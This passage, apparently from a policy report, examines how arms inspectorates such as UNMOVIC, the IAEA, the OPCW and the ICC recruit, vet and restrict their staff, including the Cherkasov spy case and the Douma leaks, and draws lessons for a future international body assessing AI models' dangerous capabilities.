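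Borrowing experts also had weaknesses. Governments sent less experienced people as the years went by. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspectors back for a second visit, so their replacements spent much of their time learning about the site and the Iraqis who ran it. UNMOVIC could keep a permanent core of staff and call in specialists from more than 50 countries. It also found that inspectors without a weapons background were useful, because they brought other skills and sometimes tempered their colleagues' judgements.

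### Access to intelligence

UNMOVIC conceded that the one-way rule "may have discouraged some information" from governments, since those that provide a tip want to hear whether it was any good, but it thought it had gained independence in return. It also thought it could more easily convince governments that their secrets were safe, because other governments no longer supplied its staff.

The Action Team's experience suggests that the rule was not the main problem. The team also received little help, even though its American deputy leader was still on loan from a US laboratory. Kelley says that American intelligence was accurate and very valuable in 1991, but that in 2002 the US government provided little, and much of it concerned suspicions that inspectors had settled ten years earlier. Only one other government gave the team significant support. Kelley blames the lack of American help on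 the Bush administration's dislike of international cooperation and the departure of the CIA's experienced Iraq analysts. Borrowing more American experts would not have solved either problem.

UNSCOM had to rely on satellite photographs that governments chose to share. By 2003 UNMOVIC could buy its own, which showed details as small as 60 centimetres, though it still used American and French surveillance aircraft at no charge. An AI body could gain similar independence by running its own tests on models, if the companies gave it access.

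### Acceptance by Iraq and the Council

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until late 2002, when American forces were gathering in the region, even though the inspectors were on UN contracts. It then cooperated closely, which Kelley attributes to its hope of avoiding an invasion. Iraq's relations with the Action Team had also improved between 1995 and 1998, after Kamel's defection, although the team still had an American deputy on loan. In both periods, Iraq's political situation seems to have mattered more than who paid the inspectors.

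Wide recruitment may still have made the inspections easier to defend. UNMOVIC thought the mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda.

No Security Council member voted against the redesigned inspectorate, but the redesign did not settle the Council's disagreement over Iraq. UNMOVIC had a College of Commissioners, a group of experts who met every three months to advise the chairman. UNMOVIC considered the college useful because it let the Council's permanent members comment informally on the inspections. The commissioners served as individuals, but some expressed their governments' views.

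### Accuracy of the findings in 2002 and 2003

The clearest evidence of the inspectors' accuracy concerns nuclear weapons. The American government had suggested that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for machines that enrich uranium. When inspectors examined a trading company's records, they found that the tubes' specifications exactly matched the casing of an Italian rocket. A team that included many forensic specialists from France and the US national laboratories then searched other trading companies. It found that a purchase of magnets that had raised suspicion was for loudspeakers, and that none of the transactions concerned a nuclear programme.

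Kelley helped run the nuclear inspections, so he is partly defending his own record. But after the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American intelligence effort, confirmed virtually all of the Action Team's findings that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

UNMOVIC's staffing rules do not explain this success, because the Action Team had kept its lent experts. Specialists from American government laboratories had helped to disprove a claim that their own government was using to justify a war, so being on loan evidently did not make every expert slant findings to suit their government. It probably helped that the evidence was purchase records and technical specifications, which colleagues from other countries could check. Judging how much of an attack an AI model devised without human help would leave more room for bias.

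UNMOVIC's work on chemical and biological weapons is harder to judge. It later wrote that with more time it could have resolved many issues and given greater confidence in the results. UNSCOM had also left questions open, including how much VX Iraq had made. Its outside experts thought Iraq could have produced far more than the 3.9 tons it admitted to, and Iraq had ingredients for about 50 tons. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and records in 1991, so neither body could easily verify what was missing.

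### What else had changed

UNMOVIC also had an easier start than UNSCOM. Iraq had hidden its programmes from UNSCOM, but it was trying to prove to UNMOVIC that it had none. UNMOVIC also inherited UNSCOM's archives, including what lent experts had learned over seven years about Iraq's factories, suppliers and officials. Much of what UNSCOM had needed specialists to find was already destroyed or on file. UNMOVIC's performance is therefore weak evidence of how well an inspectorate with the same staffing rules would have done in 1991.

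UNMOVIC's contracts and one-way rule may have helped it avoid a spying scandal like the one that discredited UNSCOM. But its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, while the reports that damaged UNSCOM most appeared more than seven years after its first inspection.

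## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspectors without clearances and secrets they may not see

The Iraq inspections were unusual for the IAEA. Its inspectors normally visit power stations, fuel plants and laboratories, where they count containers of uranium and plutonium, measure the contents, compare the results with the operator's records and check the Agency's cameras and seals. These checks, called safeguards, should reveal whether a state has diverted nuclear material into weapons. In 2022 the Agency carried them out at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

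The Agency hires its own inspectors. Its Statute closely follows the UN Charter's rules on recruitment and independence from governments, and no state has to certify that the inspectors are trustworthy. Instead, the Agency binds inspectors to secrecy and gives each inspected state a say in which inspectors it admits.

The duty of secrecy dates from the Agency's early years. Under its 1965 safeguards rules, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), staff may not disclose any "commercial or industrial secret" they learn through their work. They may share it only with the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General has authorised because their duties require it. Nobody has investigated whether those colleagues can keep a secret, so this authorisation is not a security clearance. The rules also let the Agency give the 35 governments on its Board of Governors as much specific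 information about a state as safeguards require.

Information that reaches governments is hard to protect. On 13 November 2026 the Agency sent its member states a confidential report on Iran, and the Associated Press (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026) and Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026) quoted it the same day. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes an earlier case in which officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme leaked a document that the Agency had probably already seen. Stricter vetting of inspectors would not stop governments from leaking, so an AI body would have to keep the details of an attack out of anything it sent to its members.

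### Whether the Agency vets its inspectors

Kelley, the American weapons engineer who helped run the nuclear inspections in Iraq, writes that IAEA employees have "no formal vetting or security clearance". The Agency's published rules are consistent with this. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, requires the Agency to have a system for protecting confidential information. The system must include principles for handling the information, secrecy conditions in staff employment and procedures for dealing with breaches, but the Protocol does not require background checks.

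Kelley left the Agency in 2005, so he knows its past practice better than its present one. Even without formal vetting, the Agency could still make ordinary recruitment checks, such as calling referees. Some governments have also investigated the Agency's staff for their own purposes, as the Soviet Union did with the nationals it sent there.

American regulations let inspectors see some secrets without a clearance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires a nuclear company to show an inspector any classified national security information relevant to the visit. The Commission must first confirm in writing that the person represents the Agency and may make the visit. The company must record each document it releases and the date of release, and keep that record for five years. But the rule does not cover "Restricted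 Data", the American legal category that includes nuclear weapons designs.

The United States used similar controls in Iraq. It lent the Agency's team secret photographs from a U-2 spy plane on condition that the team kept them in a safe, made no copies and showed them only to members who needed them. According to Kelley, the same terms applied to the Agency's own staff and to the weapons and intelligence experts on loan from governments. The United States was therefore willing to show secrets to people it had not cleared if it could limit what they saw and kept.

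Governments can also make a secret less revealing before they share it. Hibbs explains that a state with photographs of suspicious activity in another country will degrade them before giving them to the Agency. This hides what its cameras can do but makes the pictures harder to authenticate. An AI company could similarly remove the key steps from a transcript, but an assessor might then be unable to tell whether the model had worked them out itself.

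### One cleared engineer in South Africa

In 1993 South Africa announced that it had secretly built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Two years earlier it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans all but five states from having such weapons. South Africa did not have to show anyone what remained of the weapons programme, but it invited the IAEA to look at all of it.

The Agency's own staff could trace the uranium, but judging whether the weapons programme had ended required people who understood nuclear weapons. The Agency did not normally employ such people, and its Statute did not allow it to spread weapons designs. *South Africa*, an assessment written during the visits, warned that any weapons information would need stricter security than the Agency normally provided, because Iran and Libya were among its members.

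The Agency was also unhappy that outside experts had taken over much of its work in Iraq, and it wanted its own employees to handle South Africa. By luck, it employed one vetted American weapons engineer, Kelley. He investigated the weapons programme in about 30 working days in the field, while others spent hundreds of days reconciling the uranium figures. His clearance, however, came from the United States. He also describes himself as on loan from an American weapons laboratory during this period, so he probably depended on Washington for his next job as well.

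Kelley concluded that South Africa's account of its weapons work was true as far as anyone could determine. His colleagues could partly check this by comparing the enriched uranium that South Africa declared with what its plants had produced. If the amounts matched, little would be left over for a hidden bomb. But his colleagues could not review his judgement of the weapons themselves. South Africa had already destroyed them, along with most of the records, so he had to rely on indirect evidence.

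His work would be even harder to check today. The Agency kept the inspection reports and photographs in Vienna and did not share them with member states. Kelley says it lost the files on daily operations in the late 1990s, and that someone shredded the ones that turned up in 2008. An AI body that let only one or two people read an attack would need to keep a sealed record so that another cleared assessor could review their judgement later.

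South Africa dealt with its missiles differently, because no international inspectorate existed for them. It let American personnel destroy much of the equipment, which avoided showing secrets to a multinational staff. But no third party verified the work, so other countries had to rely on the two governments' account of the result.

### Two cleared inspectors in Libya

The Agency faced a harder case in Libya, where the bomb designs still existed. In December 2003 Libya disclosed that it had a full set of drawings and instructions from Pakistan for building a nuclear weapon. Western intelligence agencies had not known about them. Libya wanted sanctions lifted and feared an invasion like the one in Iraq, so it agreed to let inspectors see the drawings and visit the places where it might have used them.

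The Agency's members agreed that two weapons engineers, each cleared by their own country, would do this part of the work. One was the French head of the Agency's Iraq office and the other was again Kelley. They had one day with the drawings. They used them to work out what machine tools, explosives and other equipment Libya would have needed, and then visited about 20 sites to look for these items. They found nothing to contradict Libya's claim that it had never begun to build a weapon. No government briefed them on the Libyan programme beforehand, so they depended heavily on what Libya chose to show them.

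Security rules barred the two men from telling the Agency whether the drawings were accurate. They reported that the parts shown were consistent with an implosion weapon, which uses explosives to crush a core of nuclear material, and that the Agency could not model whether such a weapon would work. The Agency's other staff and most of its members had to accept their report without seeing the evidence.

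The Agency did not want to keep the drawings because it had no procedures for protecting them. The Director General first wanted them destroyed in Libya, then decided they were important legal evidence. Britain and the United States took custody of them, although they remained the Agency's property. Even the American mission in Vienna lacked permission to store weapons designs, so the drawings had to go to the Department of Energy in the United States.

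Libya's case was easier than South Africa's in one respect because two cleared inspectors from different countries could check each other. But their countries, France and the United States, were allies, and a third ally helped to store the evidence. Kelley cites a February 2004 headline that described the drawings as Chinese. If that was correct, China's rivals had examined and taken away a Chinese design, with no Chinese expert there to dispute their reading of it. Under a similar arrangement, an AI body would let American and British assessors judge a Chinese model and keep the transcripts in Washington.

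Restricting the drawings to two people may also have weakened the follow-up. At Libya's missile factories the inspectors found vacuum furnaces that Libya could have adapted to melt uranium for a bomb. The Agency put these factories on its inspection list, then almost immediately removed them because they did not handle nuclear material. Kelley blames the Agency's narrow mandate, but the officials who ran routine inspections also had not seen the drawings that made the furnaces important.

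### Machines that answer yes or no

Between 1996 and 2002, the IAEA, Russia and the United States tried to find a way for inspectors to verify weapons material without learning any secrets. Under the Trilateral Initiative, Russia and the United States would have reduced their stocks of nuclear material and let the Agency check their progress. Some of the material was still in forms that could reveal the design of a weapon, for example through its mass or dimensions.

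Access for inspectors without clearances was a sticking point throughout. Kelley writes that they could have come from up to 180 countries. That figure is probably too high, since the Agency had only 138 members in 2005, but he also says the inspectors typically include people from more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons. An inspector who took a bomb design home to one of these countries could have helped it build a bomb.

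The three parties therefore developed "information barriers". A detector would take detailed measurements of a sealed container, and a computer would compare them with values agreed in advance. The inspector would see only whether the contents had passed. This meant that the inspector did not have to be trusted with secrets, but both sides had to trust the machine. The country that owned the weapon had to be sure that the machine was not recording its secrets, and the Agency had to be sure that the owner had not rigged it to pass everything.

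Engineers built and tested several such systems, and the parties declared the project a success in 2002 but never put it into practice. According to Kelley, Russia and the United States might have tolerated some loopholes between themselves under controlled conditions, but they were more worried that inspectors from states without nuclear weapons would learn something. Rivals that both know how to make a weapon have less to lose by showing each other the details. By the same reasoning, Washington might let a Chinese assessor study an attack that Chinese models could already carry out, but not one that only an American model had found.

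An information barrier works best when the threshold is something a machine can measure, such as the amount of plutonium in a container. An AI body could use a barrier to confirm that a model had decrypted a test message, but not to distinguish the model's work from that of its expert users. That would take a machine capable of judgement, which both governments would have to trust. If they chose an AI model, they would also have to agree on whose.

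### The right to refuse an inspector

For ordinary inspections, a state can refuse inspectors it distrusts. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement of 1972, on which most countries' agreements are based, requires the Agency to obtain a state's consent before assigning an inspector there. The Director General sends the state the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. If the state objects, then or at any later time, the Agency must propose somebody else. If a state refuses inspectors so often that it impedes inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors.

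The Additional Protocol speeds up this procedure. Once the Agency tells a state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, the state has three months to reject that person. If it does not reply, the Agency can treat the inspector as accepted.

The inspected state's right to object to inspectors partly makes up for the lack of vetting. The Agency cannot search intelligence files, but the state can search its own and may know that a proposed inspector has worked for a hostile service. The state would probably refuse to give its reasons if they came from a secret source, so requiring reasons would make the right much less useful against spies. But without that requirement, a state can also reject inspectors because they are good at their jobs.

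### Iran's use of the right

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, shortly after excluding another. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors there, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. The IAEA (2023) said the inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". They had done essential work at the enrichment plants, where Iran could produce material for a bomb.

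Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the decision to exclude inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. The ministry did not suggest that the inspectors had done anything wrong, so even a perfect background investigation could not have prevented their exclusion.

The Agency accepted that Iran was entitled to exclude inspectors but said the way it had done so was unprecedented. Grossi called it a "very serious blow", according to Voice of America. The four governments condemned the decision in their *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2023). But the Board took no action at its next meeting, in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

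The Agency could offer Iran other inspectors, but it could not quickly replace what the excluded ones knew. Someone who has visited the same plant for years may notice a moved pipe or a change in an operator's explanation that a newcomer with the same grade and training might miss. So a state can make inspections worse without reducing the number of inspectors. The danger would be greater for an AI body, because very few people could judge whether a model had devised a new attack on its own. A government could exclude the best of them one at a time and still claim to be cooperating.

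The Board could resist by treating the loss of expertise as an obstacle to inspection, even when the Agency has enough people, but it would have to be willing to use that power. Kelley argues that the Agency has in practice lost its right to demand special inspections of suspicious sites because it has hardly ever tried to use it. The Board's inaction in 2023 could likewise encourage other states to reject experienced inspectors.

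### Iran's accusations since the attacks of 2025

Iran later went from objecting to particular inspectors to treating the Agency itself as a security risk. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that by the end of that month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and that on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. According to The Jerusalem Post, Iran has refused access on the grounds that the Agency would pass classified information to the countries that attacked Iran.

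Iran and the Agency agreed in September 2025 on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran declared the agreement over after the Board passed a resolution on Iran that November (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In November 2026, Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but they have not returned to any of the bombed sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

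On 12 June 2025, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters, the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran's accusation could be unfair to every inspector and still reflect a real problem. The United States has a seat on the Board and receives the Agency's reports on Iran like any other member, so it can learn a good deal about Iranian sites without recruiting an inspector. Russia has worried about information flowing the other way, from governments to the Agency. Hibbs reported in 2012 that Russian diplomats called the Agency's methods "intelligence-driven" because they feared that poor Western intelligence could lead the Agency to justify interference in countries friendly to Moscow.

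Iran has a more specific reason to worry about leaks by individuals. Associated Press reports that Iran complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. An inspector with hidden debts might be tempted to claim it. An American clearance would not reassure Iran, because the clearance and the reward would come from the same government.

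### American limits on inspectors

The United States also restricts who may inspect it. As one of the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, it accepts safeguards only at selected facilities. Under the U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits*, nationals of states that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism may not enter the country to carry out inspections under the Additional Protocol. The list has included Iran since 1984 but has never included China.

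A ban on nationalities is easy to apply because officials need only check a passport, but it is crude. An Iranian who had worked for the Agency for 20 years and fallen out with the government in Tehran could not inspect an American plant, but a citizen of a friendly country who was secretly working for Iran could. Still, a published ban gives the Agency more certainty than a right of objection, because the Agency can tell in advance who is excluded.

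The same law requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times. Escorts can keep inspectors out of restricted rooms, but they can't make them forget what they see elsewhere. Escorts also see what inspectors look at, which may show the host what the Agency suspects. At least every five years, the president must order an assessment of whether the inspected sites are protecting important secrets. The government doesn't need to know which inspectors are spies, because it prepares the sites as if any of them might be. An AI company could prepare for assessors in the same way.

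### Who pays the Agency's experts

The Agency's funding gives its inspectors some independence from individual governments. All members must contribute to its regular budget, which was $417.9 million in 2022. Some also make voluntary payments, and the safeguards programme received $27.4 million of these that year. GAO lists the salaries of temporary "non-inspector staff" among the uses for this money. The wording implies that voluntary money does not pay for inspectors, which would mean that no single government can threaten to stop funding one.

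Governments may pay for other specialists in the safeguards programme. A "cost-free expert" has a skill the Agency lacks or cannot afford, and a member state covers all or part of the cost for one to seven years. In 2022 voluntary contributions paid for 35 of these experts and 24 junior professional officers. They worked on subjects such as nuclear fuel analysis, training and data evaluation.

This division protects the people who visit the sites better than those who interpret the results. An expert who evaluates data in Vienna may influence the Agency's conclusions as much as an inspector who collects a sample. At an AI body, the difference between these roles would matter even less, because assessors would mostly read transcripts and run tests. A rule covering only people who visit a company's offices would leave much of the important work to staff whom governments could pay.

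Voluntary help also comes disproportionately from a few countries. Besides lending experts, governments train inspectors, analyse samples and develop equipment at the Agency's request. In 2022 the United States was working on 105 of these tasks and China on three. An AI body that depended as heavily on American laboratories for its methods would struggle to convince China of its independence, even if it paid every assessor itself.

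The Agency's employment rules have sometimes made it more dependent on governments. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) describes an expert with unusual skills in analysing environmental samples whom the Agency would not hire because he was over its retirement age. The United States hired him and provided him to the Agency as a part-time consultant. An AI body would need flexible rules on age, pay and length of contract to avoid borrowing such experts from governments.

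### Kelley's proposal for a standby group

Kelley thinks future disarmament work may require a standby group of inspectors cleared to see weapons information. Under the NPT, they would have to come from the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. The Agency would train them and write procedures for handling designs in advance. Kelley is recommending more people with his own background, but his experience shows why the Agency should prepare. It had a suitable engineer in 1993 by luck, and in 2004 it could draw on people who had worked on Iraq.

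Kelley writes that the inspectorate and its member states should both be satisfied that the inspectors have had vetting "of some agreed sort", but he does not say who should vet them or to what standard. In practice their home states would have to do it, since no government would let outsiders investigate its weapons scientists. The danger that home states would direct the inspectors would therefore remain.

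The Agency could reduce this danger by including experts from rival states in each team. A Russian and an American could check each other's conclusions about a South African bomb, because neither country would expose its own design. Working together on an American bomb would be much harder. An AI body would face this difficulty constantly, since most of the evidence would belong to companies in the two countries whose experts it most needed.

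A small group might also lack the right knowledge. In Libya the two weapons engineers visited a biological weapons plant and could establish only that it was not a nuclear facility. AI assessors would need to understand subjects such as cryptography, biology and computer security, and a specialist in one could easily misjudge another. The body could add specialists and show each of them only the part of the attack that they were qualified to judge.

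The right of objection would especially threaten a group this small. Libya could have ended the review of its drawings by rejecting two people. If an AI body had 12 cleared cryptographers and a government could refuse any of them at any time, a few objections might leave nobody able to judge an attack. The body could instead let each government strike a fixed number of names every year, before anyone knew which model the group would assess. A government could then keep out the people it most distrusted, but could not wait for an unwelcome investigation and reject whoever was best qualified to conduct it.

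## The International Criminal Court and the chemical weapons inspectorate: what an organisation can find out for itself

The IAEA hires inspectors without clearances and lets states reject the ones they distrust. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, goes further by vetting its staff through its own office. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that states have given up chemical weapons. The Court and the OPCW are both based in The Hague, and neither has police or intelligence powers. In 2022 the Court accepted a Russian spy as an intern, and a few years earlier two OPCW inspectors had mishandled secret material from an investigation in Syria.

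### Sergey Cherkasov

By March 2022 the Court had offered an unpaid six-month internship to a man who said he was a Brazilian named Victor Muller Ferreira. He was to be a junior analyst in the section that helps decide whether to open investigations. According to the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD (2022), he was Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Court was then investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and Georgia. As an intern, Cherkasov could have entered the Court's building, used its computer systems and looked for colleagues to recruit.

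The AIVD warned the Dutch immigration service that he was a threat to national security. The Netherlands refused him entry and put him on the first flight back to Brazil, where police arrested him.

The most detailed account of the case is the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov*, an FBI agent's affidavit from March 2023. It quotes a message Cherkasov drafted to his handlers three weeks before he flew, which began "Passed the security checks of ICC". The affidavit does not describe those checks.

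No American court has tested the affidavit's claims, because Brazil refused to extradite him to the United States. Russia also asked for his extradition. Its prosecutors said he was a heroin smuggler and not a GRU officer, according to *Russia wants a suspected spy back from Brazil* (2026), an article from the independent Russian news site Meduza. But a Russian consulate had already confirmed that the man with the Brazilian passport was a Russian citizen, so even Russia does not defend the identity that the Court accepted.

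### Which checks could have exposed him

The birth certificate in Ferreira's name dates from October 2009, more than 12 years before the internship. By 2022 Cherkasov could pass most of the checks an employer would think to make. The table's sources are the affidavit and Meduza.

| Check | What Cherkasov could offer | What might have exposed him | Who could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | A genuine Brazilian passport in the name of an invented person | His supposed mother's death certificate listed no children, and a close relative knew of none | Brazil |
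| Education | Real studies in Dublin and Washington | Nothing | Nobody |
| Past employment | A travel agent who vouched for his work | The agent was sending him money on a Russian consul's instructions | A state able to read their emails |
| Travel | A Brazilian's travel history | He had entered Brazil on a Russian passport in 2011, and Brazil had no record of him leaving | Brazil |
| Finances | An Irish bank account with over €66,000 | About 117 cash deposits, worth more than $89,000, in his American account | The Court, if he handed over the statements; otherwise a state |
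| Interview | A memorised life story | He told an American university that he had lost his parents in early childhood, but Brazilian records showed that they died when he would have been an adult | An interviewer with both sets of papers |
| Online search | No visible link to Russia | Old photographs on a Russian social network, one of them tagged with his real name | Anyone who could match his face |

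The Court could have tried the interview, the bank statements and the online search without special powers, but it would have needed luck with each. Cherkasov had prepared a five-page biography that explained his accent, his un-Brazilian looks and his dislike of fish. If the Court had asked for bank statements, he could have sent only the Irish ones. The photographs were public, but the FBI found them through a Russian phone number on the handset Brazilian police had seized. A face-matching service might have found them sooner.

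Governments with far greater powers had also missed him. The United States gave him a tourist visa, a student visa and an extension. He said the official who approved the student visa looked at his earlier visa, asked who was paying, and granted the new one "with a big smile". Legal powers are of little use if nobody has a reason to use them on a particular applicant.

Brazil held the most damaging records and had no reason to protect Cherkasov, so a full Brazilian background investigation would probably have exposed him. An ordinary criminal record check would not have, because it would have shown only whether Ferreira had any convictions. Not all Brazilian officials were reliable, either. Cherkasov reported that a woman whose job was to authenticate documents had certified his supposed father's papers, and that he had thanked her with a $400 necklace.

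Home-state vetting is therefore most useful in cases like this one, where a spy falsely claims the nationality of a third country. The spy deceives that country too, so its government has a strong reason to find out. The UN could not have relied on Moscow in the same way, because the KGB itself wrote its officers' false biographies. An AI body that did its own vetting could still ask each candidate's supposed home state to confirm that the person exists, grew up there and is the person in the photograph. This check would give the state much less influence than a clearance does.

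A long scientific career is also weaker proof of identity than it seems. Cherkasov's studies were real, though he did them under a false name. A talented cryptographer could publish genuine papers under an invented name for a decade, and their co-authors would vouch for them in good faith.

### How the Court vets people now

The Court does not appear to have said publicly what it changed because of Cherkasov. The ICC's *Requisition ID 24534* (2026), a job notice for the vetting office, describes its current methods. The office's staff contact past employers, confirm degrees with universities, search public sources and interview candidates when they find discrepancies. They then write a risk assessment. Appointees also undergo a criminal record check.

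Cherkasov's studies and his cooperative travel agent would have satisfied several of these checks. The interviews and public searches would have had a better chance of exposing him, if the office had enough time for each case. The notice describes a "high volume of vetting cases". The contract is for less than four months, and applicants need a secondary school diploma and six years' relevant experience.

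The vetting office also takes unpaid interns. The ICC's *Internship* notice is for people with less than three years' professional experience, and the work includes researching candidates and communicating with them. A spy in that post would be as well placed as the Soviet staff were in the UN's personnel offices.

The Court's member states have also stopped it from recruiting nationals of countries that have not joined or begun to join. The notice gives no reason for this rule, so it may have nothing to do with spying. The rule would not have stopped Cherkasov, because Brazil is a member. Like the American ban on some IAEA inspectors, it shuts out honest people, including Russians, Americans and Chinese, whose governments have not joined the Court.

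### Secrecy rules at the OPCW

The OPCW seems to rely less on vetting than the Court does. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a vacancy notice that closed in February 2026, requires a relevant degree and at least five years' experience. Candidates must also pass a fitness test to show they can tolerate the heat inside a sealed protective suit. Neither this notice nor the OPCW's *Recruitment Information* page mentions a clearance or a background investigation, although the organisation may make checks it does not advertise. New inspectors get a two-year contract with six months' probation. States can refuse individual inspectors, as they can at the IAEA.

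Some inspectors have probably held clearances in their home countries, since the notice accepts military or police training in place of a degree for certain weapons specialists. The OPCW would then benefit from a government's investigation without having asked for it, but it would not necessarily know what the investigation covered or whether the clearance was still valid.

The OPCW's main protection is a set of rules about information. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids staff to tell outsiders or any state, including their own, what they learn through their work on a member state. Inspectors may request only what they need for their task and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. An AI company would want the same rule, so that an assessor examining an attack on a cipher did not also take notes on how the company trained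 its model.

Each employee signs an individual secrecy agreement, whose standard text covers the period of employment and five years afterwards (OPCW, 2015). A fixed period would suit AI evidence badly because an attack on a cipher, for example, is dangerous for as long as people use the cipher, which could be two years or twenty. An AI body could instead restrict each secret until its specialists agreed that publishing it would do no harm.

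### The seven-year limit

The OPCW describes itself as a "non-career organisation", and its professional staff may normally serve no more than seven years. The limit covers nearly all of them except language staff, according to *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* by Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023), the two ambassadors who had led talks among member states on relaxing the limit.

The organisation's recent decisions on the limit do not explain its original purpose, but the limit's effects suggest some likely reasons. It stops any government's nationals from holding a senior post for decades, as several states' nationals did at the UN. It also brings in people with recent experience of industry or the armed forces, and frees posts for other countries. In the 2023 talks, some states opposed letting former staff return because this might further disadvantage under-represented regions.

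The inspectorate loses expertise when inspectors' terms end. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their terms, 21 of them team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a blog post from Uppsala University, puts the inspectorate at about 100 people, so roughly a third of it left in one year. The pandemic had given junior inspectors fewer chances to gain the experience needed to replace those who left.

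Member states have responded by making repeated exceptions. The OPCW (2011) let its Director-General extend some contracts beyond seven years as "a one-time measure". Since 2014 the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) limited rehired inspectors to three more years, capped their share of the inspectorate at a fifth, and allowed rehiring only when no other qualified candidate was available.

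The OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the limit might be hampering its work, and its members allowed up to ten employees to stay for up to three extra years. A decision by the OPCW (2025) now lets up to 20 former employees at a time return for a second seven-year term, normally after three years away. Each may return only once, so that the organisation does not become a career employer.

An AI body would find it harder to keep staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most assessors might leave long before seven years were up, in which case a limit would mainly remove the few who wanted to stay.

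It would also affect both dangers that vetting is meant to address. Like UNMOVIC's inspectors, assessors on limited terms might later need their government's goodwill. Some might also want jobs at the companies they were assessing, which would give them a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Turnover increases the number of people who could leak. If 100 assessors each served seven years, about 14 would leave every year, and after seven years there would be as many former assessors as serving ones.

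### The Douma leaks

The OPCW's most damaging known leak involved people it had employed for years. On 7 April 2018 a suspected chemical attack took place in Douma, near Damascus, and American-led air strikes on Syria followed. After investigating for almost a year, an OPCW team found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, according to *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), an analysis on the website al-Bab. The chemical was probably chlorine, possibly from two yellow gas cylinders found at the scene. The Syrian government and Russia denied that the government had carried out a chemical attack and accused the OPCW of manipulating the evidence.

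In May 2019, ten weeks after the final report, a group that disputed such findings published an internal OPCW paper on its website. The paper argued that someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand. Only the government side had aircraft that could have dropped them, so the paper supported the Syrian and Russian claim that rebels had staged the attack. According to SABC News, the organisation's head, Fernando Arias, said the final report had left the paper out because the paper "pointed at possible attribution". The team's task was to establish whether an attack had happened, not who was responsible.

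The OPCW opened an inquiry in July. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) told member states that the organisation's deputy head had led the inquiry with two outside investigators. The team interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former inspectors, whom it calls A and B, had deliberately broken the secrecy rules.

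Inspector A wrote the paper. He had helped the Douma team from the command post in Damascus and had measured and processed the cylinders, but he was not a member of the team. In July 2018 he approached companies about an engineering study without permission, and the team leader told him to stop. He then enlisted university professors and led them to believe that the OPCW had officially engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but the investigators found documents and images on it from the highest of the OPCW's three secrecy levels. He also showed his paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

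Inspector B helped draft the team's interim report and left in August 2018. He kept discussing secret details of the case with former colleagues, some of whom had no need to know them, and tried to recruit them to a campaign against the final report. The inquiry found that both men lacked much of the evidence. Neither had seen most of the analysis, which the team did in its last seven months with advice from three independent engineering and ballistics experts.

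A former inspector gave a different account. He said that by the time of the interim report in July 2018, the team had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had occurred, according to a summary of his statement circulated by the United Nations (2020). He also said that he was not a whistleblower, that he still held the OPCW in the highest regard, and that science and engineering should settle the dispute. The inquiry in effect answered part of this by reporting that Inspector B had confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed with the interim report. According to *Leaked OPCW documents*, WikiLeaks published an internal email in November 2019 and five more documents that December, most of them about how the team had prepared the interim report.

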